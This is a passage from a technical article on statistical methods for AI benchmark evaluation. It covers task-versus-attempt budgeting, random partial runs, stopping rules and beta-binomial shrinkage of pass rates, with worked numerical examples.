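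The US standards agency NIST published a guide to these methods, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). NIST's announcement of the guide, *New Report*, uses the terms benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. Some pairs of models in NIST's analysis may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

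*Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) recommends the fixed benchmark as the target for reporting a result on a published test or comparing two models on the same problems. Claims about a general ability, such as whether a training method narrows the range of problems a model can solve, usually need the population as the target. Most people who buy or release a model because of its score probably have the population in mind, since they plan to use the model on other tasks.

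In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models five attempts at each of 99 recent programming problems. Treating a model's 495 results as independent gave an interval about half as wide as it should be for the model's pass rate on new problems, and about twice as wide as it should be for its pass rate on those 99. With correct intervals for new problems, 12 of the 15 pairs of adjacent models on the leaderboard were too close to separate.

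The same choice arises for categories. Kawano and colleagues define a category's rate as the mean over all its questions in the complete evaluation set, so their target doesn't depend on assumptions about unwritten questions.

The scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and carries out its actions, can also be fixed or variable. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) estimated how reliably agent benchmarks rank what they test, on a scale from 0 to 1. Reliability was 0.94 to 0.99 for fixed combinations of model and scaffold, but only 0.15 to 0.84 for the underlying models. Even infinitely many similar tasks would have raised reliability for the models by at most 0.10, because each benchmark included so few scaffolds. A partial run with one scaffold is therefore good evidence about that combination but much weaker evidence about the model.

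### Splitting a budget between tasks and attempts

Let τ² be the variance of true rates across tasks and W the average of p(1 − p), so that one task's raw rate has variance τ² + W/m. Averaging K independently drawn tasks divides this by K:

variance of the mean = τ²/K + W/(Km)

More tasks reduce both terms, but more attempts at the same tasks reduce only the second.

For a fixed benchmark on which the evaluator has tried every task, the first term disappears. If the evaluator has tried a random K of the benchmark's N tasks, it shrinks in proportion to the share left untried:

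variance of the mean = (1 − K/N) τ²/K + W/(Km)

Here τ² is the variance across the benchmark's own tasks, computed with N − 1 in the denominator. (*Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026), a paper on compressing benchmarks, computes the variance with N in the denominator and uses an equivalent factor.) The correction hardly matters for 20 tasks out of 500, but it halves the first term for 250 out of 500.

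Suppose an evaluator can run at most 100 attempts and the true rates are uniform on 0 to 1, so that τ² is 1/12 and W is 1/6. In the last column, the target is a fixed benchmark of 100 such tasks.

| Design | Between-task variance | Within-task variance | Standard error, task population | Standard error, fixed 100-task benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks once | 0.0008 | 0.0017 | 0.050 | 0.041 |
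| 50 tasks twice | 0.0017 | 0.0017 | 0.058 | 0.050 |
| 20 tasks five times | 0.0042 | 0.0017 | 0.076 | 0.071 |
| 10 tasks ten times | 0.0083 | 0.0017 | 0.100 | 0.096 |

The within-task term is the same in every row because the total number of attempts is the same. Using those attempts on fewer tasks only adds between-task variance, so running 100 tasks once each is the best design for estimating either overall score.

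The case for running new tasks rather than repeating old ones is often even stronger on real benchmarks than in this example. On *L2-Bench* (2026), which has 1,000 language-teaching tasks with three runs each, differences between tasks made up 85% to 92% of the variance. In Zhou and colleagues' data, unlimited repetition would have narrowed the interval for new problems by only 14% for the median model. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) attributes about 80% of the variance on a multiple-choice knowledge test to the questions, and its allocation method uses all the available questions before varying anything else.

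Repeats become worthwhile when a new task is expensive to write or set up. If that costs c_task and an attempt costs c_attempt, minimising the population variance for a given budget gives

best m = √( (W/τ²) × (c_task/c_attempt) )

If pass rates are spread uniformly between 0 and 1, five attempts per task are optimal when adding a task uses as much of the budget as 12.5 attempts. On Zhou and colleagues' benchmark, the figure is about 88 attempts, because chance variation between attempts was much smaller relative to the differences between problems.

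The formula also assumes that the K tasks are independent draws. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested samples of 100 maths problems from a benchmark that makes many variants of each question template. The score's standard deviation was 2.7 percentage points with one problem from each of 100 templates, and 9.2 with ten variants of each of ten templates. When tasks share sources, the number of sources limits precision more than the number of tasks does. Qiu could predict the increase in standard deviation from a pilot, but the predictions were wrong by 13% to 35% when they left out the terms for the benchmark's finite size.

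### What one attempt per task cannot show

One attempt per task is often best for estimating the overall score, but it rules out fitting shrinkage for individual tasks. Consider a model that passes every task 50% of the time, and another that always passes half the tasks and always fails the rest. If the evaluator draws tasks at random and tries each once, every result is a fair coin flip for both models, so the evaluator can't tell them apart however many results there are.

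Yet the two models need opposite own-data weights. The first model's results are pure luck, so the weight should be 0. Each of the second model's results is the task's exact true rate, so the weight should be 1. Using the wrong weight for either model raises the average squared error from 0 to 0.25. With one attempt per task, we can estimate only the sum τ² + W, which equals μ(1 − μ) for an overall pass rate μ. The weight depends on how that sum divides between τ² and W. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove a general version of this limit for any number of attempts.

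(On a fixed benchmark the second model would score exactly 50% on every complete run, as Ye points out, while the first would vary. But an evaluator needs more than one run to see that.)

An evaluator with only one attempt per task can still choose a weight by assumption. If μ is well known, a weight of one half gives an average squared error of μ(1 − μ)/4, regardless of how the sum divides. This error is lower than that of the raw results only when luck makes up more than a quarter of the sum. For the median model in Zhou and colleagues' data, luck made up almost exactly a quarter, so a weight of one half would have brought almost no improvement.

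Trying each task a second time resolves the ambiguity. The first model would pass one attempt and fail the other on about half the tasks, and the second model never would. The share of tasks whose two results disagree averages 2W, so half of that share estimates W. With 50 tasks tried twice and uniform true rates, the estimated own-data weight would be about 0.5, with a standard error of about 0.15. That estimate is rough, but much better than knowing only that the weight lies between 0 and 1. In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) used repeated calls in a similar way on AI models that grade other models' answers. After they removed the random variation between calls, two of these judges swapped places in a ranking by sensitivity to the prompt's wording.

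Not every task needs a second run. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) ran 880 coding tasks once each and repeated 220 of them, chosen at random before they saw any results, for a total of 1,100 runs. They averaged each task's runs before averaging across tasks, so the repeated tasks didn't count double. In 15 of 16 model configurations, their intervals for the average over five planned runs of every task were narrower than those from 1,100 uniformly sampled runs, by a median of 31%. Choosing the repeats in advance matters because repeating only the failures would give a misleading estimate of how often runs of the same task disagree.

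A run with one attempt per task can still support shrinkage of category rates. If 40 randomly chosen tasks in a category get one attempt each, the binomial variance p(1 − p)/40 already includes both luck and the differences between tasks. Any further spread among the categories' raw rates is evidence of real differences between the categories.

### From target to design

| Target | Estimate to report | Effect of shrinkage | Recommended design |
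|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the fixed benchmark | Task-weighted raw mean | None with equal attempts | Try every task once, or a random subset if that costs too much; spend anything left on repeats |
| Score on a wider population of tasks | Task-weighted raw mean, with between-task variance in its error | None with equal attempts | Use as many independent tasks as possible, once each unless new tasks are expensive |
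| Each task's rate | Shrunken task rate | Large when attempts are few | Make at least two attempts at each task, and the same number for all |
| Each category's rate | Shrunken category rate | Largest for small categories | Spread attempts over many tasks in every category; one attempt per task is enough |
| Share of tasks above a threshold | Average posterior probability of exceeding it | Helps through the fitted distribution; counting shrunken rates misleads | Make several attempts at each of many tasks |

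## Drawing the partial run and deciding when to stop

Several of these designs let an evaluator run only part of a benchmark, provided that chance decides which part. With a random draw, the finished tasks differ from the unfinished ones only by luck, and the standard error already allows for that, however much the tasks vary in difficulty. If something other than chance decides which tasks finish, the raw score misses the full score by

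error = share of tasks unfinished × (pass rate on finished tasks − pass rate on unfinished tasks)

The evaluator can't calculate this error, because nobody has results for the unfinished tasks. Shrinkage can't supply the missing results, because it estimates the rate distribution from the finished tasks and so reproduces whatever is unusual about them.

### What decides which tasks finish

The order of the benchmark file is a common cause of unrepresentative partial runs. SWE-bench Verified, for example, lists its 500 bugs alphabetically by software project. The first 250 all come from astropy and Django, so an evaluator who stops halfway has no results from the other ten projects. Other files order tasks from easy to hard. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, notes that Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK's AI Security Institute, can shuffle tasks but doesn't do so by default.

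Speed has a similar effect. If an evaluator runs many tasks in parallel and stops at a deadline, most short tasks will have finished and most long ones won't. Suppose a benchmark has 50 short tasks, which a model passes 80% of the time, and 50 long ones, which it passes 30% of the time. The full score is 55%. If 45 short and 15 long tasks have finished by the deadline, the model passes 40.5 of these 60 on average, for a raw score of 67.5%.

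Filling in the 40 missing tasks at the shrunken average leaves the score at 67.5%. Weighting by length removes the error. The evaluator computes a pass rate for each length and combines the two in the proportions of the full benchmark:

0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.55

This makes the estimate less precise, because 15 long tasks now determine half the score. With one attempt per task, the standard error rises from about 5.4 to 6.6 percentage points, a small increase compared with the 12.5-point error that the correction removes. The correction also assumes that the finished long tasks are typical of long tasks. If the unfinished ones are the longest, and the model would pass only 20% of them, the full score would be 51.5%, but the weighted estimate would still be 55%. The evaluator also needs to know the length of the unfinished tasks, perhaps from earlier models' run times.

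Time limits cause the same problem when an evaluator records timeouts as missing. If the limit is part of the task, for example because users would give up after an hour, a timeout is a failure. If the limit only reflects the evaluator's budget, the result is unknown, and dropping it usually inflates the score because hard tasks take longer. Suppose a model passes 60 of 100 tasks, fails 32 and times out on 8. Dropping the timeouts gives 65%, but the score without a time limit could be anywhere from 60%, if the model would have failed all 8, to 68%, if it would have passed them all. Reporting this range is better than guessing, and if it is too wide, the evaluator can rerun the timeouts with a longer limit.

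Missing results also affect research on evaluation methods. *BayesAME* (Cordero Encinar, Cemgil and colleagues, 2026) selected 300 models from a public leaderboard and removed records with missing values, some of which came from timeouts. That left 102 models for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. If slower models were more likely to drop out, the results mostly describe faster ones.

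People also pick tasks by hand. A developer who reruns only the tasks that the previous version failed will probably get a lower score than on the full set, and a developer who picks tasks that make a good demonstration will get a higher score. Kawano and colleagues point out that in deployed systems, conversations often reach a human grader because of a complaint or a flag.

### A mild preference that more data does not fix

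Kawano and colleagues tested how much mild selection matters, using PRISM, a dataset of conversations in which users rated every AI response from 1 to 100 and chose the one they preferred. They drew samples in which a chosen response was 0.54 times as likely to appear as a rejected one, then analysed the samples as if they were random. When the sample contained 5% of the responses, the correlation between a response's rating and its inclusion in the sample had a magnitude of only about 0.03.

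Users gave the chosen responses 81.7 on average and the rest 54.1. Together with the sampling rates, these figures imply that the sample mean is about 3.7 points too low, whatever the sample size. This bias is larger than the typical per-category error of random samples, which was 2.5 points when they contained 10% of the responses and 1.7 points at 20%. Collecting more ratings only narrows the interval around the wrong value. In the test, the bias persisted as the samples grew, and coverage of the 95% intervals fell well below 95%.

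Adding an AI judge's predicted ratings doesn't correct for a skewed sample, because the method estimates the judge's errors from that same sample. Weighting each response by the inverse of its chance of selection would correct the skew, but evaluators rarely know that chance for real traffic and can't work it out from the ratings. Kawano and colleagues therefore recommend probability samples, in which every unit has a known, nonzero chance of selection.

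### Random and stratified order

On a benchmark, an evaluator can get a probability sample by shuffling the tasks:

1. Fix the task list, the time limit and the treatment of crashes before the run.
2. Shuffle the list with a recorded random seed. Use the same order for every model, so that comparisons cover the same tasks.
3. Start tasks in that order. If the plan is two attempts per task, start both before moving on.
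4. When time or money runs short, stop starting new tasks but let the running ones finish.
5. Score every task that has started, including those that failed slowly.

The last two steps matter because the first 60 tasks to start from a shuffled list are a random sample, but the first 60 to finish are not.

Stratified order also controls the mix of tasks. The evaluator groups tasks by something known beforehand, such as topic or expected length, shuffles within each group, and draws from the groups in proportion to their sizes. The finished part then has nearly the same mix as the full benchmark wherever the run stops. In the example with short and long tasks, the difference between groups accounts for 0.0625 of the total variance of 0.2475 in single-attempt results. Stratifying by length removes that part of the sampling error. For a small sample from a large benchmark, this improves precision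 about as much as running a third more tasks without stratifying.

An evaluator who wants category rates may prefer to draw the same number of tasks from each category, so that small categories get enough results. The overall score must then be calculated by weighting each category's raw rate by its share of all tasks, as in the correction for length.

### Choosing informative tasks instead

A random draw ignores earlier models' results on the tasks. Researchers have tried using those results to choose a small subset that predicts the full score. An influential early method, tinyBenchmarks (2024), uses item response theory, which comes from educational testing and describes each question by properties such as its difficulty. Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, explain that tinyBenchmarks estimates these properties from earlier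 models' results, clusters similar questions and picks the question closest to the centre of each cluster.

Yauney and colleagues measured how far apart two models must be for a subset to rank them correctly at least 80% of the time. With 10 questions from MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, the models had to differ by 12.5 percentage points for a subset curated with tinyBenchmarks and 20 for a random subset. With 500 questions, the required gap was 2 points for both. On most of the benchmarks, random subsets became competitive with curated ones at around 250 questions, so curation mainly helped at sizes too small to separate similar models.

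Estimating scores is harder when the new models are better than the ones the methods learned from. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks. In one test, the new models came from the same pool as the earlier ones. In the other, the earlier models were the weakest half of the pool and the new ones were the strongest 30%. The table shows the average gap between the estimated and full scores, in percentage points, for five of the methods.

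| Method | Similar models, 50 tasks | Similar models, 100 tasks | Stronger models, 50 tasks | Stronger models, 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of a random sample | 4.8 | 3.3 | 4.6 | 3.1 |
| Random sample with regression | 2.9 | 2.1 | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Best of 10,000 random samples, with regression | 2.7 | 2.0 | 12.8 | 11.8 |
| GP-IRT, from tinyBenchmarks | 3.3 | 2.1 | 4.7 | 3.4 |
| AIPW | 3.3 | 2.3 | 4.0 | 2.8 |

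For similar models, a regression that predicts the full score from the sampled results helped a lot. The choice of tasks hardly mattered, since searching 10,000 samples for the best one reduced the error only from 2.9 to 2.7 points. For stronger models, which are usually the ones people want to evaluate, both regressions had almost three times the error of the plain mean.

Only augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW) still beat the plain mean on average. It predicts the result on each task from earlier models' results, then adjusts the sample mean:

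estimate = sample mean + (1 − n/N) × (mean prediction on untried tasks − mean prediction on tried tasks)

where n is the number of tasks tried and N the number in the benchmark. If the sample happens to contain too many easy tasks, the predictions for the untried tasks are lower and the estimate comes down. If the predictions are useless, the two means are roughly equal and the estimate stays close to the sample mean. That protection depends on drawing the tasks at random.

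Zhang and colleagues write that the plain mean outperforms every other method if it gets twice as many tasks. In their averages, this holds for stronger models, where the plain mean of 100 tasks is off by 3.1 points and the best method with 50 tasks is off by 4.0. It doesn't hold for similar models, where the plain mean is off by 3.3 points and the best method by 2.7.

BayesAME provides the best evidence for choosing tasks deliberately. It groups tasks on which the earlier models got identical results, and assumes that a new model will behave similarly on groups with similar results. It repeatedly picks the task that should most reduce uncertainty about the full score. Cordero Encinar and colleagues compared methods by their error throughout a run, counting late errors more heavily. On six pass-or-fail benchmarks, BayesAME reduced this weighted error relative to the random-sample mean by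 20% to 37% for models similar to the earlier ones, and by 10% to 31% for stronger models.

So an estimate can beat the plain mean, even for stronger models, but most of the gain comes from the statistical model rather than the choice of tasks. In seven of the twelve comparisons, BayesAME chose tasks at random, as it does when the earlier results don't distinguish the tasks finely enough. In the other five, deliberate choice improved the measure by only 5% to 13% over the same statistical model with random tasks. Deliberate choice helped more with finer scores, by up to about a quarter, but agent tasks often have no equivalent of the score used there, such as the probability a model assigns to the correct answer.

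Curated subsets also complicate shrinkage. Tasks chosen for being informative aren't typical of the benchmark, so a rate distribution fitted to them may not describe the remaining tasks. Drawing tasks at random and using earlier results only for prediction avoids this problem.

### Stopping once the estimate is precise

With tasks in random order, evaluators can stop after any number of tasks, as long as they choose that number in advance. With an adaptive rule, they use the results so far to decide when to stop. BayesAME, for example, stops when its estimate has settled and its uncertainty interval is narrow enough. Pilditch's method, optstop, applies the same idea to repeated attempts. It fits a Bayesian model in which the tasks' true pass rates share a distribution, and computes a 97% credible interval, a range with a 97% posterior probability of containing the true value.

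Optstop stops repeating a task when that task's interval is narrow enough, and ends the evaluation when the interval for the average is narrow enough. It can also stop before reaching the target width if an interval has almost stopped shrinking, so evaluators should report the width they reached. Tasks end up with different numbers of attempts, so the raw score should again be the task-weighted mean.

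Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings, covering three kinds of score (pass-or-fail, ordered categories and continuous) at low, middle and high performance. Eight settings had 200 tasks and one had 198, with ten attempts per task. Every run continued to the end while the software recorded where the rule would have stopped it, so the early and full scores came from the same responses. With a target width of 5 percentage points, the rule would have saved an average of 81% of the attempts, with a range of 57% to 97%. Stopping early would have changed the score by 0.6 points on average and 2.2 at most.

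The savings were smaller for pass-or-fail scores, ranging from 59% to 84%, and were smallest where the pass rate was near 50%. They also depend heavily on planning ten attempts per task. Even in the pass-or-fail setting with the largest saving, the rule used 318 attempts on 200 tasks, more than it takes to try every task once. A single-attempt run would probably have given a wider interval, though.

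Pilditch also checked whether stopping early changed the average score by less than a set margin, which was 2 points for pass-or-fail scores. Six of the nine settings met this standard and three were undecided, including two of the three pass-or-fail settings. A pooled analysis of all nine found an average effect close to zero, and Pilditch treats this as resolving the undecided cases. That seems too strong, because pooling pulls each setting's result toward the others. The continuous settings dominate the average because they had by far the narrowest intervals, and they are weak evidence about pass-or-fail scores.

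In a separate simulation without early stopping, intervals that should have contained the true rate 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time. Pilditch attributes this to limited data and to the indirect way the model estimates a population mean. The second reason seems to explain nearly all of the shortfall. The intervals were for the average pass rate on the tasks in the run, but the simulation checked them against the average for a wider population of tasks. Differences between tasks made up half the variance, so leaving them out makes the intervals too narrow by a factor of √2, which alone would reduce coverage to 82%. An evaluator who stops before trying every task needs to include the between-task variance, even when estimating the pass rate on a fixed benchmark.

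Precision rules are riskiest when successes are rare. A model that passes 1% of attempts has about a 37% chance of failing 100 in a row, and the interval will then be narrow and close to zero. When the estimated pass rate is below 1%, optstop guards against this by multiplying the interval's width by five before checking it. None of the nine settings triggered this safeguard, since the lowest pass rate was about 5%, but Pilditch tested it separately on synthetic data.

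### Stopping on a good result

Stopping because the score looks good biases the raw rate upward. Suppose an evaluator checks the score after 50 randomly chosen tasks, stops if it is at least 60%, and otherwise continues to 100. If the model's true pass rate is 55%, about 29% of runs stop early, with an average score of 63%. The average raw score across all runs is 56.2%, because only runs with lower early scores get another 50 tasks, which tend to bring their scores closer to 55%.

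The bias can be much larger for individual tasks. If the evaluator retries each task until it passes, up to five times, a task with a true pass rate of 0.5 has a raw pass rate of 0.69 on average.

For a task with true pass rate p, a particular sequence of s passes and f failures has probability pˢ(1 − p)ᶠ, whether or not the evaluator planned to stop there. Bayes' rule therefore gives the same posterior under any stopping rule that depends only on the results already recorded. Statisticians call this the stopping rule principle.

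Suppose true rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the evaluator uses that distribution as the prior. If the evaluator runs each task until it passes, up to five attempts, the raw rates average 0.63, while the true rates and the posterior means both average exactly 0.50. A task that passes on the first attempt gets a raw rate of 1 and a posterior mean of 2/3, which is the average true rate of the tasks that pass on the first attempt.

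However, the posterior is right only on average over the prior. Under this rule, tasks with a true rate of exactly 0.5 still get a posterior mean of 0.54 on average. The prior also has to be correct, and empirical Bayes estimates it from the same data that the stopping rule affected. Pilditch notes that the stopping rule principle strictly applies only to fixed priors. Optstop's prior for individual tasks depends on the data, but Pilditch defends this by arguing that the prior's influence fades as attempts accumulate.

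That defence doesn't help much with only one to five attempts per task, so how the evaluator fits the prior matters. In the retry example, using the average raw rate would centre the prior at 0.63. Maximum likelihood avoids this error, given enough tasks and a suitable family of distributions, because it also uses the likelihood pˢ(1 − p)ᶠ.

No prior corrects for stopping based on information outside the recorded results. For example, if an evaluator stops because the remaining tasks look hard, the finished tasks no longer represent them. Evaluators can prevent this by setting the target width, checkpoints and maximum budget before the run.

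## Fitting a beta-binomial model to the results

How far an evaluator should shrink each raw pass rate depends on how widely the true rates vary. The beta-binomial model estimates this spread directly from the counts of passes and failures. It doesn't assume the results are roughly normal, so it works with as few as two attempts per task.

### The model and its estimate

The model has two layers. Each task has a true pass rate p, drawn from a Beta(a, b) distribution, and given p, the number of passes y in m attempts is binomial. The beta distribution covers the range from 0 to 1, with a density proportional to

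pᵃ⁻¹ (1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹

and a mean of μ = a/(a + b). If a and b are both 1, all rates are equally likely. If both are well above 1, most rates lie near the mean. If both are below 1, the rates pile up near 0 and 1, as they do when a model nearly always passes some tasks and nearly always fails the others.

After y passes and m − y failures, Bayes' rule multiplies the density by pʸ(1 − p)ᵐ⁻ʸ. The product has the same form as before, so the posterior is another beta distribution, Beta(a + y, b + m − y), and its mean is the shrunken estimate:

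estimate = (a + passes) / (a + b + attempts)

The same estimate can be written as a weighted average of the task's raw pass rate and the overall mean:

estimate = w × (y/m) + (1 − w) × μ, where w = m/(m + a + b)

The own-data weight w depends only on the number of attempts and the prior strength, a + b. The prior acts like a + b extra attempts, of which a were passes. *Rgbp* (Tak, Kelly and Morris, 2016), which describes software for fitting this model, notes that an estimate moves more than halfway to the mean when the prior strength exceeds the number of attempts. A task with no attempts has a weight of zero, so its estimate is μ.

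### Ten tasks with five attempts each

The evaluator still has to find a and b. The method of moments chooses the values that reproduce the mean and variance of the raw rates. Let ȳ be the mean raw rate and V the sample variance of the raw rates, computed with K − 1 in the denominator. If all the tasks had the same true rate, luck alone would give a variance of about ȳ(1 − ȳ)/m. Solving the beta-binomial formulas for the prior strength gives

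a + b = ( ȳ(1 − ȳ) − V ) / ( V − ȳ(1 − ȳ)/m )

Suppose a model passes 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 5 and 5 of its five attempts at ten tasks. That is 28 passes in 50 attempts, so ȳ = 0.56 and ȳ(1 − ȳ) = 0.2464. The squared distances of the ten raw rates from 0.56 add up to 1.424, so V = 1.424/9 = 0.1582. Then

a + b = (0.2464 − 0.1582) / (0.1582 − 0.0493) = 0.0882/0.1089 = 0.81

Multiplying a + b = 0.81 by the mean gives a = 0.45, which leaves b = 0.36. The weight on a task's own data is 5/5.81, or about 0.86. A task with no passes in five runs gets an estimated pass rate of 0.45/5.81, or about 0.08, and a task with five passes gets 5.45/5.81, or about 0.94.

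The fitted prior also gives estimates for tasks with missing attempts. A task with only two attempts, both passed, would get 2.45/2.81, or 0.87, and an untried task would get 0.56. Both estimates assume that the attempts are missing for reasons unrelated to difficulty.

### Eight categories of ten questions

Now suppose a model answers ten randomly chosen questions in each of eight categories, once each, and gets 4, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8 and 9 right. The units are now categories, and m is the number of questions in each. The mean is 52/80 = 0.65, so ȳ(1 − ȳ) = 0.2275. The squared distances add up to 0.18, which makes V = 0.18/7 = 0.0257. Luck alone would give 0.2275/10 = 0.0228, nearly as much. The prior strength is therefore

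a + b = (0.2275 − 0.0257) / (0.0257 − 0.0228) = 68

The weight on a category's own data is 10/(10 + 68), or 0.13. (The 68 is calculated from unrounded figures, so it differs from the 70 that the rounded ones would give.) The category with 4 passes out of 10 gets an estimate of 0.62 and the one with 9 out of 10 gets 0.68, so the gap between them shrinks from 50 percentage points to 6.

The categories have twice as many attempts as the tasks, yet their own results get far less weight. The reason is how the variance of the raw rates divides between luck and real differences:

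| | Ten tasks | Eight categories |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of raw rates | 0.158 | 0.0257 |
| Estimated part due to luck | 0.022 | 0.0224 |
| Estimated part due to real differences | 0.136 | 0.0033 |
| Own-data weight (real part ÷ total) | 0.86 | 0.13 |

Luck adds almost the same variance to the results for tasks as to those for categories. The tasks differ so much that luck hardly obscures the differences. The categories, however, seem to have true rates within several points of one another, so most of the difference between 4 out of 10 and 9 out of 10 is probably luck. Shrinkage is strong only when the true rates are close together compared with the noise.

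If the fitted distribution is right, the average squared error of the shrunken estimates is w times that of the raw rates, as with normal data. Shrinkage would then remove about 14% of the average squared error for these tasks and 87% for these categories.

Real benchmarks can be even more polarised than the ten tasks. Zhou and colleagues used the method of moments to fit a beta-binomial model to each AI model's results on their programming problems. On average, an AI model passed either none or all of its five attempts on 80% of the problems. The prior strengths were all below 0.7, so the own-data weights ranged from 0.88 to 0.99. On such a benchmark, an evaluator with five attempts per task gains little from shrinking the task rates.

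### A test for spread beyond chance

Before interpreting differences between categories, the evaluator can check whether luck alone would explain them. A simple test compares V with the variance expected if all true rates were equal:

X² = (K − 1) × V / ( ȳ(1 − ȳ)/m )

If the rates are equal, X² roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom, whose average is K − 1. For the ten tasks, X² is 28.9 against an expected 9, and chance would produce a value at least that large less than 0.1% of the time. For the eight categories, X² is 7.9 against an expected 7, and chance would produce a value at least that large about 34% of the time.

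The chi-squared approximation is rough when there are few attempts, and a permutation test avoids it. The evaluator shuffles the passes and failures among the cells of the grid, recalculates V, repeats this a few thousand times, and counts how often the shuffled V is at least as large as the original V.

A high p-value doesn't mean the categories are equal. If eight categories had ten questions each and their true rates had a standard deviation of 14 percentage points, the test would detect the variation at the 5% level only about a third of the time. The evaluator should therefore not use the test to choose between full pooling and raw rates. The own-data weight already adjusts the amount of shrinkage gradually.

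Overdispersion is variation beyond what a binomial model predicts, and it can remain even after a model allows for differences in task difficulty. In *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, Buran and Čadek add a beta-binomial layer to a model that separates each agent's ability from each task's difficulty. The layer has a single concentration parameter, which plays the same role as the prior strength. Adding it markedly improved the fit on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and on Toolathlon, a benchmark for agents that use tools. Agent rankings barely changed, with correlations of at least 0.995, but standard methods substantially underestimated the uncertainty.

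Extra variation can arise because the true rates differ, or because attempts at the same task aren't independent. For example, a server fault might spoil all five attempts at one task. Pass counts from a single batch look the same in both cases, but the right amount of shrinkage differs. If attempts at the same task are positively correlated, five of them contain less information than the model assumes, so the own-data weight is too high. Repeating some tasks on another day would help distinguish the two causes. Zhou and colleagues ran each problem's five attempts as separate requests within one batch job, and they acknowledge that caching or changes in the provider's service could have made the attempts dependent without their checks detecting it.

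### Fitting by maximum likelihood

Maximum likelihood uses the whole pattern of counts instead of only their mean and variance. Under the model, the probability of y passes in m attempts is

C(m, y) × B(a + y, b + m − y) / B(a, b)

where C(m, y) is the number of ways to arrange y passes among m attempts and B is the beta function, which standard software can calculate. The evaluator multiplies these probabilities over all the tasks and searches numerically for the a and b that make the product largest.

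For the ten tasks, this gives a = 0.59, b = 0.47 and a prior strength of 1.06, compared with 0.81 from the method of moments. The difference barely changes the estimates, because the weight on each task's own data falls only from 0.86 to 0.83. The last column shows the estimates from a uniform prior for comparison.

| Passes out of 5 | Raw rate | Moments | Maximum likelihood | Uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
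| 0 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.86 |

When every pass rate comes from the same number of attempts, the method of moments is a good default. Anyone can check it by hand, and it leaves the overall mean unchanged. It also depends less on the true rates following a beta distribution. Among estimates that move every observed rate the same fraction of the way to the mean, the one with this own-data weight has the lowest average squared error for any distribution of true rates with the fitted mean and variance.

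Maximum likelihood is usually better when there are many tasks with different numbers of attempts, because it accounts for how much information each task provides. It also remains valid when the evaluator stopped repeating a task because of its recorded results, and it uses the data more efficiently if the beta distribution describes the rates well. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* fits the model this way. With five attempts at each of 3,600 science questions, a single beta distribution scored better than a mixture of several on a standard criterion in every case.

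The method of moments can also handle unequal numbers of attempts. Brown alternated between estimating the mean, giving more weight to players who had batted more, and estimating the spread around it. One round was almost as accurate as repeating the process until the estimates stopped changing. The 2005 baseball test showed that this method can be safer than maximum likelihood when the number of attempts is related to the true rate, for example when hard tasks have fewer scored attempts.

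Neither method needs many attempts per task if there are enough tasks. When Zhou and colleagues used only two of their five runs, the estimated variance between problems differed from the five-run estimate by 0.0096 on average, which is small compared with a typical value of about 0.17. They warn that the fitted a and b are sensitive to this variance when both are far below 1. This sensitivity rarely matters for a single task's estimate, because with five attempts, prior strengths of 0.2 and 0.4 give the task's observed pass rate weights of 0.96 and 0.93.

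### When the estimated spread is zero or negative

When X² is less than K − 1, the raw rates vary less than expected from chance alone, and the moment formula gives a negative variance between tasks, which is impossible. The estimate was positive in all of Zhou and colleagues' fits to the full data because tasks differ so much. Negative estimates are far more common with categories than with tasks. If eight categories have identical true rates, the estimate is negative about 57% of the time.

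The usual fix is to set the variance to zero, which makes the prior strength infinite and gives every category the overall mean. This is reasonable as a rough estimate, but it treats weak evidence of differences as proof that there are none. A single answer can determine whether the estimated variance is negative. If the model had got 5 right instead of 4 in its worst category, the estimated variance would have been negative and the own-data weight zero. If it had got 10 right instead of 9 in its best category, the prior strength would have been 16 and the weight 0.38.

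Maximum likelihood is even more prone to estimating zero variance. When all categories have the same number of attempts, it tends to do so whenever X² is less than K, while the threshold for the method of moments is K − 1. X² is 7.9 for the eight categories, so maximum likelihood gives every category an estimate of 0.65, although the method of moments estimates some real variation between them. *Estimating Random Effects via Adjustment for Density Maximization* (2011) shows for normal data that when the true variance is close to zero, maximum likelihood estimates it as exactly zero more than half the time. *Estimation of finite population proportions for small areas* (2023), a survey application, refitted a related model to 500 simulated datasets, and 110 of the fits gave zero variance or failed to converge.

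Both papers recommend adjusting the likelihood so that its maximum can't be at zero variance. Tak and colleagues do this for the beta-binomial model. When every category has the same number of attempts, their adjustment amounts to dividing the likelihood by the prior strength before maximising it, so the maximum can't be at an infinite prior strength. They also average over the unknown mean. A simpler calculation that fixes the mean at 0.65 gives a prior strength of about 10 for the eight categories, which puts a weight of 0.5 on each category's own data. The category with 4 passes in 10 attempts then gets an estimate of 0.52, compared with 0.62 by the method of moments and 0.65 by maximum likelihood.

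Eight categories of ten questions are too few to tell which of these is right, but the consequences of being wrong differ. The table shows how much each weight would reduce the average squared error relative to the raw rates, for two possible true prior strengths.

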